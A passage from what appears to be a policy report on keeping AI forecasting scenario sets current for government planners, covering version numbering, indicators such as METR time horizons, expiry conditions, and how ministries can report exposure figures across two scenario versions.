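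Researchers also have good reasons to use RCP8.5 even if they don't expect it to happen. Strong warming makes the effects of climate change easier to distinguish from natural variation, and using the same pathway as earlier studies lets researchers compare results. These reasons justify keeping the scenario available, but not presenting it as the expected future. A ministry that sees it labelled "business as usual" on a chart can't tell that it was included because it is useful for comparison.

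For AI, a slow scenario is most at risk of this. A finance ministry could go on using Progress Stalls as its cautious case for years because it has always done so and the results are reassuring.

### Scenarios too detailed to update

The US Defense Department gave its armed services common planning scenarios, with agreed assumptions and data, as a starting point for their analysis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Defense Strategy* (2019) that the department had not kept this material complete and up to date, partly because its detail and complexity made it cumbersome to produce and analyse.

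The scenarios' age was only one of three problems the GAO found. The services also mostly tested forces close to those they already planned to have, and seldom challenged their key assumptions. The department had no means of analysing the services' forces together. As a result, its leaders did not get the support they needed to decide what forces the national strategy required. Newer scenarios would not have fixed the last two problems, so this case is only partly about updating.

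An AI scenario set should be simple enough that its owner can replace a capability path in an afternoon. If a new starting value means rewriting five detailed narratives and holding another round of workshops, the owner will probably keep the old value.

### Who maintains the set, and how it numbers the versions

A shared set needs one owner with a budget for maintaining the scenarios as well as writing them. In Britain the natural owner would be the Government Office for Science. For an international set, it could be whichever body runs the secretariat. The owner decides when to release a new version, publishes a full list of the changes, and keeps every old version available.

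The version number should tell users how much work a change makes for them:

| Type of change | Example | Version | What users do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | METR's correction of March 2026 | 1.0 to 1.0.1 | Check whether their result depends on the corrected figure |
| New value | The free system arrives a year earlier | 1.0 to 1.1 | Run the plan with both values |
| New definition or scenario | Labour displacement becomes a separate axis | 1.1 to 2.0 | Run the plan on both versions and match the scenarios |

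Even a correction needs a new version number. METR called its measurements "Time Horizon 1.1" both before and after its March 2026 correction, so a planner who cites version 1.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 could mean either 14.5 or 12 hours.

The owner can make updates easier by dividing the set into a fixed core and replaceable values. The core contains the parameter definitions, the reporting form and the way of counting results, such as months of exposure. The replaceable values include starting points, doubling times and dates. Levels of ability belong in the core, and the owner should define them by what AI can do rather than by comparison with the present. If level 3 means "completes software projects that take a person a month", it can mean the same in 2030 as in 2026. When AI exceeds the top level, the owner adds another above it.

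### Indicators and expiry conditions

The UK guide asks departments how they would know which scenario they are moving towards and what they would need to monitor. It leaves them to find the answers. Thirteen departments could choose thirteen different indicators, so the owner should publish one list. For the UK set, it might look like this:

| Scenario | Possible indicator | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
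| Slow Burn | The doubling time of the time horizon exceeds a year | About four months |
| Open Frontier | Open-weight models match the best closed ones within a month | About three months |
| Augmented Growth | Half of British firms use AI and unemployment is stable | About one firm in four |
| Transformation Economy | Most British firms use AI and unemployment reaches recession levels | About one firm in four |
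| Take-Off | AI progress at two or more developers is at least twice as fast as before | 1.9 times at Anthropic |

A good indicator distinguishes one scenario from the others. "AI writes nearly all code" would be a bad indicator because it is true both in scenarios where progress slows and in those where it continues.

The owner also has to decide beforehand how to treat uncertain readings. The Indian Express reports a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's 1.9, so the company may or may not have passed the threshold of two. METR notes that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. Without a rule, officials will judge whether the indicator has been met according to whether they fear Take-Off. The rule could be to use the central estimate and require two developers to pass the threshold.

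Missing readings also need a rule. In mid-August 2026, METR's tracker had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and the last model it had added was from 8 May. METR says it has limited capacity and that nobody should treat the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models. An owner who read three months without new readings as three months without progress would wrongly move towards Slow Burn. Checking against a second chart doesn't always help, because Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its values directly from METR's analysis and will agree with it even if METR has made a mistake.

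An expiry condition tells users when to stop relying on a scenario. Three would cover most cases:

- The scenario reaches a fixed date, such as a year after publication, and nobody has reviewed it.
- Two models pass the value that the scenario gives for its final year, measured on the same version of the tasks as its starting value.
- The scenario's path goes beyond what the chosen test can measure reliably.

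The second condition requires two models so that one noisy measurement can't retire a scenario. Under this rule, the measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 would have prompted a review of Progress Stalls in December 2025, two months before publication. The measurements of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview would have retired the software value in Progress Stalls by 8 May 2026. The owner could then have issued version 1.1 with a stall at a higher level and left the other three scenarios unchanged.

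Frequent updates also cause problems, because a ministry that needs two years to replace its software can't redesign the project every time METR adds a model. The owner could therefore change values once a year, on a date users know in advance, and change them sooner only when an expiry condition is met.

### Running plans on both versions

When a new version comes out, users should run their plans on both versions for perhaps six months. For example, in 2026 Northland's health ministry plans to finish replacing its hospitals' old software in December 2030. Version 1.0 has the free system arriving in January 2029, so the ministry reports 24 months of exposure. During the next year, the ministry finds the money to finish in December 2029. Meanwhile, the owner publishes version 1.1, which moves the arrival to January 2028. The ministry runs its new plan on the new version and again reports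 24 months, even though it now plans to finish a year earlier.

A member of parliament who compares the two reports will conclude that the ministry spent a year and a good deal of money for nothing. Running both plans on both versions gives a different picture:

| | Version 1.0 (arrival in January 2029) | Version 1.1 (arrival in January 2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan of 2026 | 24 months | 36 months |
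| Plan of 2027 | 12 months | 24 months |

Change in the published figure = (12 − 24) + (24 − 12) = −12 + 12 = 0

The first bracket holds the version fixed and shows that the better plan cut exposure by 12 months. The second holds the plan fixed and shows that the earlier arrival added 12 months. Parliament needs to know both that the ministry's plan improved and that its hospitals are in as much danger as before.

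The two effects can't always be separated cleanly. Suppose Southland brings its finish date forward from June 2030 to June 2028. On version 1.0, its exposure falls from 18 months to 0, an improvement of 18 months. On version 1.1, it falls from 30 months to 6, an improvement of 24. The improvement is smaller on version 1.0 because exposure can't go below zero, so the last six months of the speed-up aren't counted. Ministries should therefore publish all four exposure figures instead of a single "effect of the plan".

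Running five scenarios a second time would take 650 working days across thirteen departments, based on the earlier estimate that each scenario occupies ten officials for a day. Departments can avoid most of this by repeating only the scenarios whose values have changed. Having three departments do the double run and the rest apply the average difference would not work, because an earlier arrival that adds 12 months to Northland's exposure might add nothing to a transport ministry's plan.

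After several updates, comparing the first version with the latest requires a double run at every update, and the comparison fails if one is missing. The owner could guard against this by keeping one scenario, such as the free system's arrival in January 2029, unchanged for the life of the set. Northland would report its exposure in that scenario every year in a separate column headed "for comparison only", and use the current version to set its budget.
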